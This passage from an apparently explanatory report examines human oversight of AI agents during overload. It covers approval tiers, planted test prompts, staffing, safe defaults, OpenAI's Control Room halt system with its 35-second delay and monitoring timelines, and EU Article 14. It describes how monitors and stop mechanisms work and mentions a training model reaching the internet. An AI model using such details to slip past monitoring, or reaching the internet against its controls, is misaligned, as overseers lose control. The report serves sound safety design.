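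Anthropic has published no figures on how often control returns to a person or how well people decide afterwards. A gentler fallback worth testing would let a blocked agent keep reading logs and gathering evidence but not change anything. The engineer would then receive a diagnosis with the blocked command and have one decision to make about the repair.

### Limits on what reaches the overseer

An escalation limit caps the number of requests that agents can send to a person in a given time. Suppose an overseer can deal with ten items in ten minutes, and six of those items are the plant's own alarms. That leaves room for four requests from agents. The limit is useful only if the designers have decided what happens to the fifth. If it simply waits, the overseer sees a shorter list, but just as many requests still need an answer.

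AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud-computing company, sorts agents' actions into three tiers by how much harm they could do and whether somebody can reverse them. Agents take the safest actions alone, take middle-tier actions while notifying an operator, and wait for approval before taking the rest. If nobody responds within a time limit, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. AWS also advises companies to track the length of the approval queue, which would have revealed the overload that an alarm log misses.

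The advice is sensible, but AWS reports no test of it. The middle tier could also make a flood worse unless its notifications went to a separate list, like other alerts. Otherwise, an agent that recovers a plant in 40 small, reversible steps would add 40 notifications to the alarm screen while the operator was looking for the one alarm with a different cause.

The tiers are also harder to fix in advance than they seem because, as with alarm priorities, the right tier can depend on what else has failed. Starting a standby pump is easy to reverse and would probably need no approval. But if the outlet valve is shut, the pump could damage itself within minutes, and stopping it would not undo the damage. Letting individual users choose the tiers has not worked well so far, judging by Yan's experiment, in which people who wrote their own policies blocked the least overreach.

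The only evidence on how many requests to escalate comes from a simulation in which Turan assumed how quickly a tiring reviewer's performance declines. A company could get better evidence by measuring this in its own reviewers.

### Approving plans instead of steps

An agent that needs four actions to recover the column could request approval for all four at once. The overseer would then make one decision and could see how the steps fit together. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though that does not show that they catch more dangers.

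Approving a plan is riskier when the data are bad, because one false reading can make every step wrong. The agent could guard against this by listing in the plan what it expects to happen. If it planned to clear the column's outlet pipe, for example, it would predict that the level would rise once the pumps had stopped, and it would have to stop and report if the level stayed at 52 percent. The overseer would not need to suspect the sensor in advance.

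Such a plan would use little of the overseer's time and would test the diagnosis against new data. No study appears to have tried it during an alarm flood. The plan also depends on the agent making a prediction that could fail, because a vague one such as "the pressure may change" would not expose a wrong diagnosis.

### Planted test cases

One way to stop people missing rare dangers is to plant harmless fakes among the real cases. Airport security services, for example, use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener learns right afterwards whether the weapon was real, and the service learns how many of the fakes its screeners catch.

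The same method could work for approval prompts, since the vendor in Anthropic's trial did much the same once per session. Suppose a reviewer answers 100 prompts a day and two of them are planted, which gives 40 results after 20 working days. If the reviewer caught 24, the catch rate would be 60 percent, give or take 15 points, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

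Planting fake dangerous prompts would also make apparent dangers much more common, from perhaps one prompt in 1,000 to one in 50, which might keep reviewers more alert. But reviewers might come to assume that any alarming request is a test, and checking the fakes takes time, which is scarcest in a flood. A company could suspend the fakes during a real incident, but it would then need drills to learn how reviewers perform under load. There seem to be no published trials of planted prompts as a regular safeguard for AI agents, so the case for them rests on experience with other kinds of searching.

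### Staffing for the peak

In the earlier example of 20 people supervising 300 agents, a shared fault made every agent ask for help after every five minutes of work. If each answer takes a minute and no agent has to wait for one, each agent asks once every six minutes, so the 300 agents make 50 requests a minute. The company would need at least 50 people to answer them, and somewhat more to handle requests that happen to arrive together.

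On a normal day those 50 people would receive five requests a minute between them and be busy for a tenth of their time. People become less vigilant during long idle periods, and few companies will pay for so much idle time. Fire brigades and ambulance services accept something similar because having too few people in an emergency is worse.

The same calculation can be used to find how many agents a team can support. Twenty people can answer 20 requests a minute, which is enough for 120 agents if each sends a request every six minutes. When a shared fault appears, the company could keep 120 agents working and put the other 180 in a safe condition before they get stuck. Waymo did something like this when it suspended rides and withdrew its cars, but it acted almost an hour after requests had risen well above normal.

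A third possibility is for the overseer to answer once for many agents. If 200 self-driving cars request permission to cross at a traffic light that is out, the overseer could make one careful decision instead of 200 hurried ones. A mistake would then affect all 200 cars, so it would be wise to try the answer on a few first.

### A safe state when nobody answers

Any of these arrangements can fail, so the system needs a default that works without a quick reply or good data. Stopping or refusing an action suits only some tasks. The table gives examples of what could happen when an agent gets no reply or no longer trusts its data.

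| Agent's task | If it simply stops | A safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old files | Nothing changes | Leave the files alone |
| Driving through a dark junction | The car blocks the road | Clear the junction and park |
| Running a column with a doubtful level reading | The automatic controller keeps draining it | Stop the feed, the outflow and the heat |
| Training a new model | The company loses computing time | Pause |

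The column's default is useful because it does not depend on knowing which reading is wrong. With nothing flowing in or out at the bottom and no heat, the column should neither empty nor overfill for some time. The plant loses production, and the upstream tank will eventually fill, but the operator has time to send someone to read the gauge.

An interlock does this automatically. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The same applies to an agent's response, or to an overseer's answer to a prompt. Interlocks have by far the longest industrial record of the safeguards here, but they can fail when the equipment they control is degraded. In one OperAItor scenario, an interlock orders a vent to open fully and the vent is too degraded to do so. Interlocks also need reliable sensors of their own, or they can become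 hazards themselves, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

A missed mistake is less serious when the action can be reversed. A coding agent can work on a copy of a project, so a user who finds an error an hour later can discard the copy. This protects an overloaded reviewer better than faster prompts would, because the review can wait until the reviewer has time. Many actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email or burning gas in a flare.

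### How quickly a company can stop its agents

Central stops are meant to halt every affected agent when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), the monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them afresh each time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

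That last feature avoids FirstEnergy's problem, where a failed alarm system looked the same as a quiet grid. It suits research, since a halted experiment costs money but rarely endangers anyone. In a plant or a fleet of cars, the same rule would stop every agent mid-task, so each would need a safe state to switch to.

The 35 seconds also covers only the last step, stopping the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring surfacing something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to investigate. If both steps took the full time, an hour could pass before anyone decided to stop the job. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that hour and seven in the final 35 seconds. Speeding up the alert and investigation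 would therefore help much more than speeding up the halt. By November the monitors could also pause a job themselves, which removes the wait for a person when they do.

OpenAI's rule for those 30 minutes is that staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. A team that is too busy to reach a conclusion should therefore end up stopping the agent, whereas an approval prompt makes "yes" the easiest answer for a tired person. The rule still relies on people to carry out the pause, and frequent false alerts would tempt them to dismiss the next one quickly. A timer that paused the job automatically would be more dependable under load.

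One of OpenAI's newer controls works almost like an interlock. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The condition is simple, and nobody has to approve the stop.

OpenAI estimated in August that automatic monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. But automatic monitoring can expand as the number of agents grows, while a team of human reviewers cannot expand at short notice.

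These systems are already in use, unlike most of the ideas for rationing attention. But a stated limit of 35 seconds is weaker evidence than a published drill in which a company halts thousands of agents at once while part of its network is failing. Refusing further output also does not undo what an agent has already done, and it may not stop a program the agent has already started.

### What Article 14 requires

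The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply and in road traffic, as well as AI in many medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, the companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

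- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The requirement for a safe state is the strongest of these in an alarm flood, because it makes designers work out in advance what the system should do when it is stopped. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is much weaker, since even trained doctors followed a model's bad advice in the trial that Amoei and colleagues describe.

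For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible safeguard, although both people may misjudge the same faces.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no maximum response time and no limit on how many requests one person may handle. A company could assign 300 agents to one overseer who has a stop button and has taken a training course, and argue that it had complied. Whether regulators would accept that depends on how they interpret "effectively".

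The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
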